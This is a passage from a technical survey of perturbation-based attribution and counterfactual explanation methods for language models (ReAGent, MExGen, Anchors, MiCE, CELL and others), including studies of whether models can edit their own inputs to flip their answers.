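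The ReAGent paper tested the method on three GPT and three OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The prompts were short passages that should lead to a particular word, questions about why characters in a story did something, and the openings of Wikipedia biographies. The methods compared with ReAGent included three gradient methods, three that use attention weights, and LIME.

To judge the scores, they used soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which set random parts of each token's embedding to zero instead of removing whole words. If a token's score is 0.4, soft comprehensiveness sets each number in its embedding to zero with probability 0.4, while soft sufficiency keeps each number with that probability. The results below are logarithms relative to randomly assigned scores, so 0 is no better than chance and higher is better for both measures.

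| Prompts | ReAGent, comprehensiveness | Best other method | ReAGent, sufficiency | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable word | 5.40 | 1.87 | 1.14 | 0.45 |
| Story questions | 4.50 | 2.16 | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| Biographies | 1.98 | 1.91 | 1.09 | 0.77 |

These averages over the six models hide some losses. On biographies, at least one other method beat ReAGent on comprehensiveness for all three GPT models. For GPT-2 1.5B, LIME scored 5.79 and ReAGent scored 2.93.

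Zhao and Shan also ran a test on the smallest GPT model without damaging embeddings. Each passage contained a cue, such as "Japan" for "Tokyo", and an irrelevant sentence added as a distraction. They checked whether the highest-scoring tokens from each method included the cue and avoided the distraction. ReAGent included the cue in 93% of passages and avoided the distraction in 71%. The average of the model's attention weights scored almost the same, at 94% and 71%. ReAGent's large lead therefore depends on the soft measures.

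### RoBERTa substitutes compared with random words

A table in Zhao and Shan's appendix compares replacement words predicted by RoBERTa with words drawn at random from the vocabulary. It gives the average number of rounds before stopping and the two soft measures.

| Model | Rounds, RoBERTa | Rounds, random | Comprehensiveness, RoBERTa | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, RoBERTa | Sufficiency, random |
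|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 354M | 244 | 4,041 | 2.27 | 5.58 | 2.36 | 1.95 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 239 | 4,379 | 5.11 | 8.17 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| GPT-J 6B | 364 | 3,126 | 2.74 | 6.91 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| OPT 350M | 108 | 3,776 | 3.14 | 3.95 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| OPT 1.3B | 265 | 4,291 | 4.66 | 7.51 | 0.81 | 1.14 |
| OPT 6.7B | 259 | 4,878 | 7.49 | 9.43 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Random words scored higher on comprehensiveness for all six models and on sufficiency for four, though for OPT 6.7B the difference in sufficiency was less than 0.01. They also needed far more rounds. OPT 6.7B averaged 4,878 rounds with a limit of 5,000, which suggests that most runs never met the stopping rule. Random words of the same part of speech as the original fell in between on speed. They did worse than RoBERTa on comprehensiveness for five models but better on sufficiency for four.

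Zhao and Shan conclude that the alternatives to RoBERTa don't consistently give more faithful scores and that RoBERTa reaches good scores much sooner. That is a fair argument for using RoBERTa to save time, but it doesn't show that plausible substitutes give more faithful scores, which was the original reason for preferring them. Since ReAGent also did well with random words, much of its lead over the other methods probably comes from the repeated replacements rather than from RoBERTa.

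The case for random words is weak too. Some of their advantage may come from the extra rounds. Each round adds to the running totals, so thousands of rounds can concentrate the scores on a few tokens much more strongly than a few hundred rounds can, and the soft measures depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. The test may also favour random words because an embedding with values randomly removed is as unnatural an input as a sentence with random words. Tests based on deletion favoured deletion in the same way in Pham and colleagues' experiments. The measures are also noisy. On the smallest GPT model, changing ReAGent's settings moved soft comprehensiveness between 1.48 and 4.01, a wider range than the gap between random words and RoBERTa for OPT 350M.

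Even with RoBERTa, ReAGent requires a lot of computation. Each round takes two runs of the tested model, one for the update and one for the stopping rule. At 239 rounds per repeat, three repeats take about 1,400 runs to explain one output token. Leave-one-out scoring of a 36-token prompt takes 37 runs, but Zhao and Shan didn't include it in their comparison.

### MExGen and long documents

This much computation would be hard to justify for a news article of a thousand words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed MExGen for long texts like this, mainly for summarizing them and answering questions about them. It scores the whole output at once, works with units larger than tokens, and limits the number of runs.

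If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the original output. Otherwise, it uses a second model to compare the original and new outputs. It can compute the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, or use BERTScore, which matches individual tokens in the two texts by their embeddings in context. It can also use BARTScore, which here measures the probability of the original output given the new one, or a natural language inference model, which estimates how likely each text is to follow from the other.

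On news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarization model, the importance rankings from embedding similarity and BERTScore had a correlation of 0.91. The rankings from log-probability correlated less closely with those from BERTScore (0.58) and BARTScore (0.43). The choice of output measure can therefore change which sentences look important even when the perturbed texts are the same. The researchers recommend log-probability when it is available, because its rankings did well on every evaluation measure they used.

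MExGen first scores whole sentences. It then divides the highest-scoring ones into phrases of up to ten words and scores the text again, leaving the other sentences whole. Suppose a document has 20 sentences of five phrases each, or 100 phrases in total. If MExGen divides only the top three sentences, the second round has 17 sentences and 15 phrases, or 32 units. With leave-one-out scoring, the two rounds take 53 runs, while scoring every phrase would take 101.

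The shortcut can miss repeated information. If two sentences both state the fact that the summary needs, leave-one-out scoring gives both a low score, as it did with the two warning signs in the triage note. MExGen might then never divide either sentence.

MExGen offers two alternatives that sometimes remove several units together. The first, C-LIME, works like LIME but removes at most two or three units at a time instead of about half the text. It uses about ten perturbed texts per unit for small models and five for large ones, so 100 units take about 1,000 or 500 runs, whereas LIME's default is in the thousands regardless of length.

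The other alternative, L-SHAP, approximates Shapley values by varying only a unit's neighbours. For unit s with a set of neighbours N, the score is

score of s = 1/(K + 1) × Σ over A of [ S(text without A) − S(text without A and s) ] / C(|N|, |A|)

A runs over every set of up to K neighbours, including the empty set, and C(|N|, |A|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula averages the effect of removing s over sets of the same size and then over the sizes. With two neighbours on each side and K = 2, each unit has 11 sets (one empty, four with one neighbour and six with two), so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the length of the document. But L-SHAP never removes two distant units together, so if the two warning signs were far apart, each would again get a score of zero. C-LIME could remove both at once, although it would rarely do so in a long text.

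All these versions delete the units. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried masking words and filling the gaps with BERT, but saw no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. They note that this agrees with Pham and colleagues' mixed results.

### Automated and human evaluations of MExGen

In the main automated test, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring units until 20% of the text was gone, measuring how far the output moved from the original as they deleted. The table below gives the areas under the resulting curves for four of the eight combinations of dataset and model, and higher is better. PartitionSHAP, a method from the SHAP software library, scores spans of tokens and used at least as many runs of the model as MExGen.

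| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Questions on a passage, Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Questions on a passage, Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight combinations. The exception was Flan-UL2 on the longer summaries. Leave-one-out scoring was never more than about 10% below the better of the other two versions, so it is a reasonable choice when each run takes a lot of compute.

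The cleanest comparison is between C-LIME and the version of LIME in the Captum library, because both used the same units and the same number of runs. C-LIME did clearly better, which supports removing only a few units at a time. However, this comparison was possible only for DistilBART on short news summaries. The test also deletes text, as MExGen does when it calculates its scores, so it can't show whether replacing units with likely substitutes would have produced better scores.

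Another experiment compared MExGen with the models' own accounts of what they had used. DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller Granite-3.3-8B summarized an article and then ranked its most important parts. On short news summaries, Granite's own ranking had an area of 9.5, compared with about 19 for MExGen using log-probabilities. With BARTScore as the measure, the areas were 12.4 and 15.4. The gap was smallest for DeepSeek-V3 on longer summaries, where the model's own ranking had an area of 13.5, compared with 14.1 for C-LIME, and leave-one-out scoring did no better than the model's ranking. Newer models might close the gap.

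In the human evaluation, 88 machine learning practitioners saw news articles with the important passages highlighted in two different ways, and judged which highlighting better explained how DistilBART had produced its summary. They considered the highlighting based on BERTScore more faithful in 57% of the judgements, and the one based on log-probability in 35%. They also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed about equally in the automated test.

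They saw no significant difference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, whose areas for the same model and dataset were 13.6 and 9.4. A method can therefore be much worse at finding the text that affects the output and still look just as convincing. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured people's perceptions, not fidelity. The participants saw only the article, the summary and the highlights, so they could not check how the summary would change without a given passage.

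### Trying 10,000 substitutes

ReAGent tries a sample of substitutes and MExGen uses none, but with a short prompt, researchers can try almost every common token in each position. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues did this in *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) for prompts written by an algorithm. The "evil twin" of a natural prompt is a string that looks like nonsense but produces the same continuation. In an example from an earlier study by Melamed and colleagues (2024), several models were more likely to explain how stars form after "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" than after an ordinary question.

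Melamed and colleagues tested such prompts by replacing tokens with an unknown-word token, and found that this strongly affected the output. But a test that uses only one replacement token can't show whether the model depended on a particular token or whether almost any ordinary token would have worked.

Rakotonirina and colleagues generated 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B, using gradients to shortlist tokens and then running the model on the candidates. They first deleted any token whose removal left the model's continuation exactly the same. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. They then replaced each remaining token in turn with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in Pythia's training data, producing about 17 million perturbed prompts.

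They found that 76.4% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average was 303 substitutes per token, but the median was only 15. Tokens they call fillers, which many unrelated tokens can replace, raise the average. Other tokens, which they call keywords, have only a few substitutes, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Changing the last token of a prompt almost always had a drastic effect on the continuation.

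The 76.4% figure includes every token for which at least one of the 10,000 substitutes leaves the continuation unchanged. This doesn't mean that most of the tokens don't matter. For a token with the median of 15 such substitutes, a randomly chosen substitute would change the continuation 99.85% of the time, so an average over random words would correctly show that the token matters. The figure is better evidence against relying on a single favourable substitute, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

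Fillers also show that deletion and replacement can give different results. All the tokens tested here had survived the pruning, so deleting any one of them changed the continuation. Yet hundreds of other tokens could replace some of them. The model apparently needed a token in that position, but not that particular one. A deletion score can't distinguish this need from dependence on the token's meaning.

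These prompts are unusual, and an algorithm optimized every token in them. Rakotonirina and colleagues report similar results for five other Pythia and OLMo models, and say some of the same effects appear with natural prompts. The comparison also used only the text of the continuation, so it could miss changes in probability.

### Weighting substitutes by the tested model's own probabilities

Most of the 10,000 tokens would never occur in that position in real text. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, test the whole vocabulary but weight each token by how likely the tested model considers it. Their score for a token is

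A = log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The denominator is the same kind of average as in Kim and colleagues' input marginalization, but the weights come from the tested model instead of BERT, which may assign different probabilities to the same words.

A GPT-type model doesn't directly give the probability of a word in the middle of a sentence, so Shilpika and colleagues calculate it with Bayes' rule. They weight each candidate word in proportion to its probability given the text before it, multiplied by the probability of the rest of the prompt given that candidate.

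Suppose the prompt is "The dog barked" and the response is "at". The figures below are invented and assume that only three words can replace "dog".

| Candidate | Probability after "The" | Probability that "barked" follows | Product | Weight | Probability of "at" as the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00200 | 0.939 | 0.30 |
| man | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.00010 | 0.047 | 0.10 |
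| tree | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 0.014 | 0.05 |

The weighted average probability of "at" is 0.287, so the score of "dog" is ln(0.30 / 0.287) = 0.04. The score is low because "barked" makes "dog" easy to guess, so "dog" adds little information. If the weights were based only on the text before the gap, "man" would have the largest weight, the average would be 0.125, and the score would be 0.88.

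Like input marginalization, the score can therefore understate how much the model relies on predictable words. If the original token's weight is w, the score can't exceed −log w. For "dog" the limit is 0.06, however strongly the model relies on the word.

Shilpika and colleagues partly deal with this by also reporting the entropy of the weights, which is zero when only one token fits and highest when every token is equally likely. When the score is near zero, low entropy indicates that the token is predictable, while high entropy indicates that many different tokens fit and the choice makes little difference to the response. Near-zero scores with high entropy were more common in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these models had learned the patterns of their training data less well. A tester can use the entropy to see when a low score may be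 due to predictability, but it doesn't measure how much the model uses the word.

Negative scores show where other tokens would make the response more likely. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a rambling answer to a prompt that labelled its text "Passage", which the tokenizer splits into "Pass" and "age". The token "age" had a negative score, and the preferred replacement was "entence". Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer, but so did changing only the ending, which gave the non-word "Passentence". A better answer therefore doesn't prove that the model understood the new label.

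The main disadvantage is the amount of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt requires about 1.5 million perturbed prompts. The experiments used a supercomputer but covered only seven prompts and eight models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Shilpika and colleagues plan to try using only the most likely tokens, and Kim and colleagues' experience with BERT suggests that this could work well. Calculations on graphics processors can give slightly different probabilities each time, so the experiments used settings that remove this variation. Without them, a score very close to zero might be just noise.

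On six of the models, they compared their scores with those from ReAGent, LIME, deletion-style occlusion and two gradient methods, and report that theirs were better than or close to the others in most cases. One test measures how the response's probability changes as the highest-scoring tokens are taken out of the prompt. The researchers say they replace these tokens instead of masking them, but they don't name the replacement. Pham and colleagues' results show that this choice can decide which method scores best. The comparison also uses only seven prompts, which is too few to rank the methods reliably.

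### HETA and the same soft measures

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use replacement as only one of three sources of evidence. HETA's score for token i is

score = Mᵢ × (β Sᵢ + γ Iᵢ)

Mᵢ measures how much information flows from the token to the output position through the model's attention. Sᵢ measures how sharply the gradient of the output's log-probability changes as the token's embedding changes, so it can detect effects that the gradient itself misses when it is close to zero. Iᵢ is the effect of masking the token. β and γ set the weights of Sᵢ and Iᵢ.

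Iᵢ compares the next-token probabilities p before masking with the probabilities q afterwards, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

I = Σ p × log(p / q)

Like the Hellinger distance, this measure takes every token in the vocabulary into account. But it has no upper limit and becomes very large if a token that was likely before becomes almost impossible.

Because Mᵢ multiplies everything else, a token with a low attention value gets a low score even if masking it changes the output a lot. The score therefore doesn't measure only the effect of a replacement. HETA also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't replace ReAGent or MExGen for a model that returns only text or probabilities.

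To test whether the scores fall on the relevant text, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 passages that join part of a story to a piece of science text and a question about the science. They subtract the scores on the story from the scores on the words that support the answer. HETA got 4.80 for GPT-J and 5.10 for a LLaMA model, compared with 3.60 and 3.78 for ReAGent, the best of the other methods. They state that the scores in each passage add up to 1, in which case the difference couldn't exceed 1. The published figures must be on some other scale, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of the gaps. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking chose the supporting words, so the test measures agreement with their choices, and the tested model could rely on different words and still answer correctly.

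Pramanik and colleagues measure faithfulness with soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency, as Zhao and Shan adapted them for text generation. These measures set random parts of the embeddings to zero instead of inserting words. Random words scored better than RoBERTa's predictions on soft comprehensiveness for all six models, so a high score on these measures is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a natural change in the prompt.

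## Searching for the words that keep or change an answer

Testers use one search to find a small set of words that keeps the answer the same while the rest of the text varies, and another to find the smallest edit that changes the answer. Attribution scores rank the words in a text, but the ranking doesn't show which words would be enough to produce the answer or which change would reverse it.

The two searches can find different words in the same text. In the triage note, keeping either warning sign is enough to keep the answer the same, however the rest of the note is changed, but changing the answer requires removing both signs.

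### Words that keep the answer

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a search for words that usually keep an answer the same when the other words change, and called such a set an anchor. Suppose a classifier rates "This movie is not bad" as positive. If "not" and "bad" form an anchor, the rating should stay positive for "This audio is not bad", "This novel is not bad" and most other sentences that keep those two words.

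Two numbers describe an anchor A. Let x be the original text and z a perturbed text drawn at random by a sampler.

precision(A) = P(the answer for z is the same as for x, given that z contains A)

coverage(A) = P(z contains A)

Precision measures how reliably an anchor keeps the answer, and coverage measures how often the anchor applies. Adding a word to an anchor can only lower its coverage, so the method searches for the anchor with the highest coverage among those whose precision exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95.

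To estimate precision, the tester holds the anchor words fixed, samples replacements for the others and counts how often the answer stays the same. The figures below are invented, and the sampler replaces each non-anchor word with a probability of 0.5.

| Words kept | Texts rated positive, out of 100 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 51 | 1 |
| movie | 55 | 0.5 |
| bad | 50 | 0.5 |
| not | 54 | 0.5 |
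| not, bad | 97 | 0.25 |

Neither "not" nor "bad" looks promising alone, because the sampler replaces the other word about half the time, leaving phrases like "not good" or "very bad". A search that kept only the best single word would continue with "movie" and might never try "not" and "bad" together. Ribeiro and colleagues build anchors one word at a time but use beam search, which keeps several candidates at each stage and is therefore less likely to miss the pair.

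The precision estimated from these counts is also uncertain. If 97 of 100 texts keep the rating, the true precision could still be as low as about 0.92, but if 970 of 1,000 do, it is very probably above 0.95. To save runs, the algorithm samples more texts for candidates that are hard to tell apart and fewer for those that are clearly worse. It accepts an anchor once the precision is above the threshold with a chosen level of confidence.

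That guarantee applies only to the texts the sampler produces. Alibi's documentation page *Anchors* describes anchors as "locally sufficient conditions", where "locally" refers to texts similar to the original. Alibi's language-model sampler draws evenly from 100 candidate words by default, which can give a different anchor from a sampler that favours likely words. Coverage also depends on the sampler. In the table, any two-word anchor would have a coverage of 0.25, so that number doesn't estimate how many real reviews contain "not bad".

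In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people who saw anchors predicted a model's answers on new examples more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations or no explanation.

### MiCE and RELITC

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) trained a separate editor to make edits that change the tested classifier's answer. They started with T5, the infilling model, and used the classifier's gradients to find the tokens that mattered most for a label. They masked 20% to 55% of each text, put the label in front of it and trained T5 to restore the missing words, so that it learned to fill gaps with words that suit a given label.

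To edit a positive review, MiCE puts "negative" in front of the text, masks the most important words and has the editor fill the gaps. The main difficulty is deciding how much to mask, because masking too little leaves the answer unchanged and masking too much makes the edit larger than necessary. MiCE uses a binary search between 0% and 55%, masking less after a success and more after a failure. It tries four masking levels with 15 fillings each, for up to three rounds, and starts each new round from the three most promising edits.

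MiCE changed the classifier's answer on every film review in the test, altering 17.3% of the words on average. On multiple-choice reading questions, it succeeded 91.5% of the time and altered 33.1% of the words. Edits to film reviews were more than twice as large (36.9%) when the editor never saw a label. After the first round, each further round takes 180 runs of the classifier and 180 generated fillings.

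The edits also revealed a fault in the classifier. In one positive review, MiCE changed the rating at the end from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier's answer became negative although the rest of the text was overwhelmingly positive. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. When the target was "negative", MiCE removed some words unusually often, including "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the score, sometimes even when the rest of the review contradicted it.

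In *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*, Betti, Abrate and colleagues (2023) also masked the most important words, but focused on the order in which to fill the gaps. Their method, RELITC, sets the order by the entropy of the predictions for each gap, which is low when the model strongly favours a few words. They report that RELITC takes less time and makes fewer changes than competing methods.

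### Contrastive prompts for generated text

MiCE and RELITC explain classifiers, so an edit succeeds if it changes the label. A chatbot's response has no label, and almost any edit to a prompt will change some of the response's wording. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) therefore lets the tester choose a score for how much the response has changed. The method looks for a contrastive prompt, a slightly changed prompt that makes the model give a different kind of answer, and it needs only the model's responses.

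For an original prompt x₀, the problem is to

minimise f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

Here x is a candidate prompt, and LLM(x) is the model's response to it. The function f measures the size of the edit, which Luss and colleagues define as the number of times they masked and refilled part of the prompt. The function g scores the change in the response, and δ is the threshold for counting that change as a success.

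They use three versions of g. The preference score comes from a model trained to predict which of two responses people would find more helpful. If it gives the original response 0.7 and the new one 0.3, the score is 0.4. The contradiction score uses a natural language inference model:

g = p₂ − p₁

where p₂ is the probability that the new response contradicts the original, and p₁ is the probability that the original contradicts itself. A good inference model gives a p₁ close to 0, so subtracting it mainly corrects for the model's own errors.

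For summaries, Luss and colleagues use BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 0.2a + 0.8(1 − b), where a is the overlap between the two prompts and b is the overlap between the two responses. Two similar documents with very different summaries get a high score.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to a prompt about "right-wing conservatism" by saying that political trends are complex. Removing "right-wing" from the prompt produced a response that contradicted the first. In another example, the model gave an informative answer when the prompt asked about the most important part of its job instead of the worst part.

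### One round of the search

The simpler of the two search algorithms is m-CELL, where "m" stands for "myopic". It splits the prompt into substrings of one, two or three words, then masks each substring in turn and fills the gap with T5. It runs the tested model on every new prompt and scores the responses. If the best score reaches the threshold, the search ends. Otherwise, m-CELL keeps the best prompt and repeats the process on the substrings it hasn't yet replaced.

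In this invented example, the prompt is "Is it rude to leave a party early?" and the model answers "No, it's usually fine". Splitting the prompt into two-word substrings gives four substrings. The threshold is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.02.

| Words masked | New prompt | Response | p₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it | Why is it rude to leave a party early? | It can seem ungrateful. | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| rude to | Is it okay to leave a party early? | Yes, it's usually fine. | 0.10 | 0.08 |
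| leave a | Is it rude to join a party early? | It can be. | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| party early | Is it rude to leave a wedding ceremony? | Often, unless it's urgent. | 0.48 | 0.46 |

No score reaches 0.5, so the search continues from the wedding prompt with the other three substrings. If T5 replaces "leave a" with "interrupt a", the model might answer "Yes, very rude" and the score might be 0.90. The search would then end with two replacements after seven runs, not counting the original prompt.

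This may not be the smallest edit. "Interrupt a" might have been enough by itself, but T5 happened to generate "join a" in the first round. A tester can check by undoing each replacement separately and rerunning the model.

The example also shows a weakness of the contradiction score, which compares the responses without the questions. "No, it's usually fine" and "Yes, very rude" contradict each other as sentences, but one is about leaving a party and the other is about interrupting a wedding. Both could be correct, so a high score isn't evidence that the model is inconsistent.

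The published pseudocode for m-CELL differs slightly from the formula. After the first round, it compares each new response with the response to the current prompt instead of the response to the original prompt. It could therefore accept a response that contradicts an intermediate response but agrees with the original one, so a tester who implements the method should score the final response against the original response again.

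### Searching within a budget

In the worst case, m-CELL has to replace every substring. For n substrings, this takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 runs, which is 10 for the party question but 45,150 for a 300-word article split into single words.

CELL, the main algorithm, has a fixed budget of runs. It starts from several seeds, which are prompts with one or more substrings already replaced. Some seeds come from the original prompt, so that the search keeps trying new places to edit, and others build on earlier edits.

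CELL then narrows the search. Suppose it has 8 seeds and 72 runs for them. It first tries 3 further replacements for each seed. The 4 best resulting prompts become the new seeds and get 6 replacements each, and the 2 best from that round get 12 each. Every round uses 24 runs, but later rounds concentrate on the most promising edits. If no prompt has reached the threshold, CELL starts again with a new set of seeds. When the budget runs out, it returns the best prompt found, even if its score is below the threshold.

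### Edit sizes, flip rates and model calls

Luss and colleagues tested both algorithms on 500 prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions about moral issues. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Edit size is the number of word changes divided by the length of the original prompt, and the flip rate is the share of prompts for which the search found a contrast.

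| Score | Words per substring | Edit size, m-CELL | Edit size, CELL | Flip rate, m-CELL | Flip rate, CELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 85% | 89% |
| Preference | 2 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 90% | 95% |
| Preference | 3 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 88% | 95% |
| Contradiction | 1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 56% | 58% |
| Contradiction | 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 59% | 71% |
| Contradiction | 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 54% | 68% |

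Making a response less helpful was much easier than making it contradict the original. CELL usually found more contrasts than m-CELL, with slightly larger edits. With single words and the contradiction score, CELL led by two percentage points, which is no more than the standard error. Two words per substring looks like a good compromise, since using three made the edits larger without finding more contrasts. CELL's flip rate on the contradiction score was higher for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at 66% to 79%.

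When the tested model summarized news articles, m-CELL needed about as many runs as CELL for short articles but many more for long ones. CELL's number of runs levelled off as the articles got longer. Luss and colleagues stopped m-CELL after two minutes per article, so without that limit it would have needed more runs on long articles than they measured.

They also compared CELL with asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rewrite the prompt, with as few edits as possible, so that the new response would contradict the original response. Across seven temperature settings, which control how random the output is, CELL's prompts produced a contradiction 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for the model's rewrites. An automated judge found CELL's prompts closer in meaning to the original prompt in 51% to 61% of cases, and the model's rewrites closer in 36% to 48%.

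The gap in contradictions is weak evidence of how well the model suggests edits, because the model had one attempt and never saw the result, while CELL tested many prompts and kept the best. CELL also chose its prompts using a contradiction score similar to the measure used in the comparison. A fairer test would let the model propose as many edits as CELL tries and run each one.

### Several edits can change the same answer

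In the "right-wing" example, removing that word and changing nothing else in the prompt was enough to reverse the model's response. Luss and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model called political trends complex because the prompt mentioned right-wing conservatism. The edit supports a weaker claim, since changing some other word might also have reversed the response.

Suppose a model approves a loan only if the applicant has a steady income and no missed payments. Changing either fact leads to a refusal, so there are two minimal edits. A search that stops at the first edit that changes the answer finds only one of them, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the other fact did not affect the decision.

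MiCE's edits suggest that this happens with real text. Ross and colleagues compared them with edits that people had made to 76 film reviews. All the edits reversed the classifier's answer. MiCE changed a similar share of the words (17.9%, compared with 14.9% for the human editors), but it changed only about 30% of the words that the humans had changed. Some of MiCE's edits may also have included unnecessary changes, since Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their search can't rule out that part of an edit would have been enough.

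The right edit also depends on which alternative answer the tester has in mind. Ross and colleagues use the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", whose answer is "the drawer". Removing "not" changes the answer to "on the bed", while replacing "clean" with "dirty" changes it to "in the laundry hamper". Each edit explains why the answer was "the drawer" rather than that particular alternative.

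A replacement word can also add evidence of its own, as "warm" did when it replaced "forced" in Harbecke and Alt's example. A tester therefore also has to try more neutral words to find out whether the original word was necessary.

When the model picks its words at random, an edit can also appear to change the answer by chance. If an edit with no real effect has a 2% chance of producing a different answer, a search that tries 100 such edits has an 87% chance of finding at least one apparent success. The tester can guard against this by running the original prompt and the successful edited prompt several more times. Comparing the edit with a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning helps separate the edit's effect from the model's sensitivity to wording.

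### Models that edit their own inputs

A tester can skip the search and ask a model what would have changed its answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes an early version of this test, in which the tester asks the model for a paragraph with the opposite sentiment and "as few edits as possible". If models could correctly report what their answers depend on, this would take one request instead of hundreds of runs.

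Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such edits are as small as they could be. Ordinary text has too many possible edits to check them all, so they used short descriptions in which each feature had a limited number of values. In one task, the model was given a person's age and level of education and had to decide whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Mayne and colleagues ran the model on all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 education levels, which showed exactly which changes would reverse each answer. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each.

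Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, were asked to edit each description so that their own answer would change. The same model then answered again in a new conversation, using the edited description. With no instruction to keep the edit small, o3 succeeded every time, but its edits were much larger than necessary. When the edit had to raise o3's valuation of a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest allowed value for every feature in 46% of cases (four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet). These edits show only that o3 rates a very large house as expensive.

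When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the models' average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest successful edit 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. When they gave Llama 3.3 70B the income task in 50 different wordings, 91.4% of its failed edits failed with every wording, so the models' answers were not simply unstable. In a separate test, o3 always picked the closest of four options, so trouble measuring distance couldn't explain the strongest models' failures either. They also read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning and found that it never tried to predict its own answer to the edited description. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate on house prices only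 from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models to edit ordinary text so that their own answer would change to a specific new one. When the models were simply asked for an edit, between 42% and 99% of their edits to short film reviews succeeded, depending on the model, but the successful edits were large, with an average edit distance of 42% to 80% of the text's length. On school mathematics problems, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time with a simple request. When the models first had to name the parts of the problem they based their answer on and then change only those, one Mistral model's success rate rose from 0% to over 70%, but the other six models stayed at 10% or below. In one case, a Llama model had to change a problem about the weight of a box so that its answer would be 25. It changed the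 first weight from 2 to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26.

Their results also show why the second run needs a new conversation. When the original answer and the plain request for an edit stayed in the conversation, the same Mistral model's success rate on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86%. The earlier messages contain the target number, so the model may repeat it without solving the edited problem. Even in a new conversation, one reply isn't enough if the model samples its answers. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that the method used by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues is sound only for deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input.

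Experiments by Kalyvas and colleagues in 2026 seem more encouraging. Their prompts also asked for minimal changes, yet the largest Llama and Qwen models changed their own answers 87% to 94% of the time. This may be partly because replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes the meaning of a review enough to make it clearly positive, while adding two years to someone's age changes the meaning only slightly. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, but they note that this doesn't establish that an edit was the smallest possible.

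The two studies also seem to disagree about whether stronger models do better. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship, while Kalyvas and colleagues found that size mattered most. But much of the improvement Kalyvas and colleagues found came from models smaller than any that Mayne and colleagues tested, which all had at least 27 billion parameters. Averaged over the three kinds of prompt, the flip rate on film reviews was 12% for the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 89% with 32 billion and 87% with 72 billion.

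A language model's edit is therefore a reasonable candidate for a search, as long as the tester runs the edited input through the tested model before treating the edit as an explanation. *FitCF* uses attribution scores to guide a language model's edits, then includes the edits that change the label as examples in the prompt. *iFlip* (2026) revises an edit repeatedly, using feedback that includes the tested model's confidence and the words with high attribution scores. In its experiments, iFlip balanced changing the answer with keeping the edit small better than three earlier methods did.

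## Whether the intended change caused the effect

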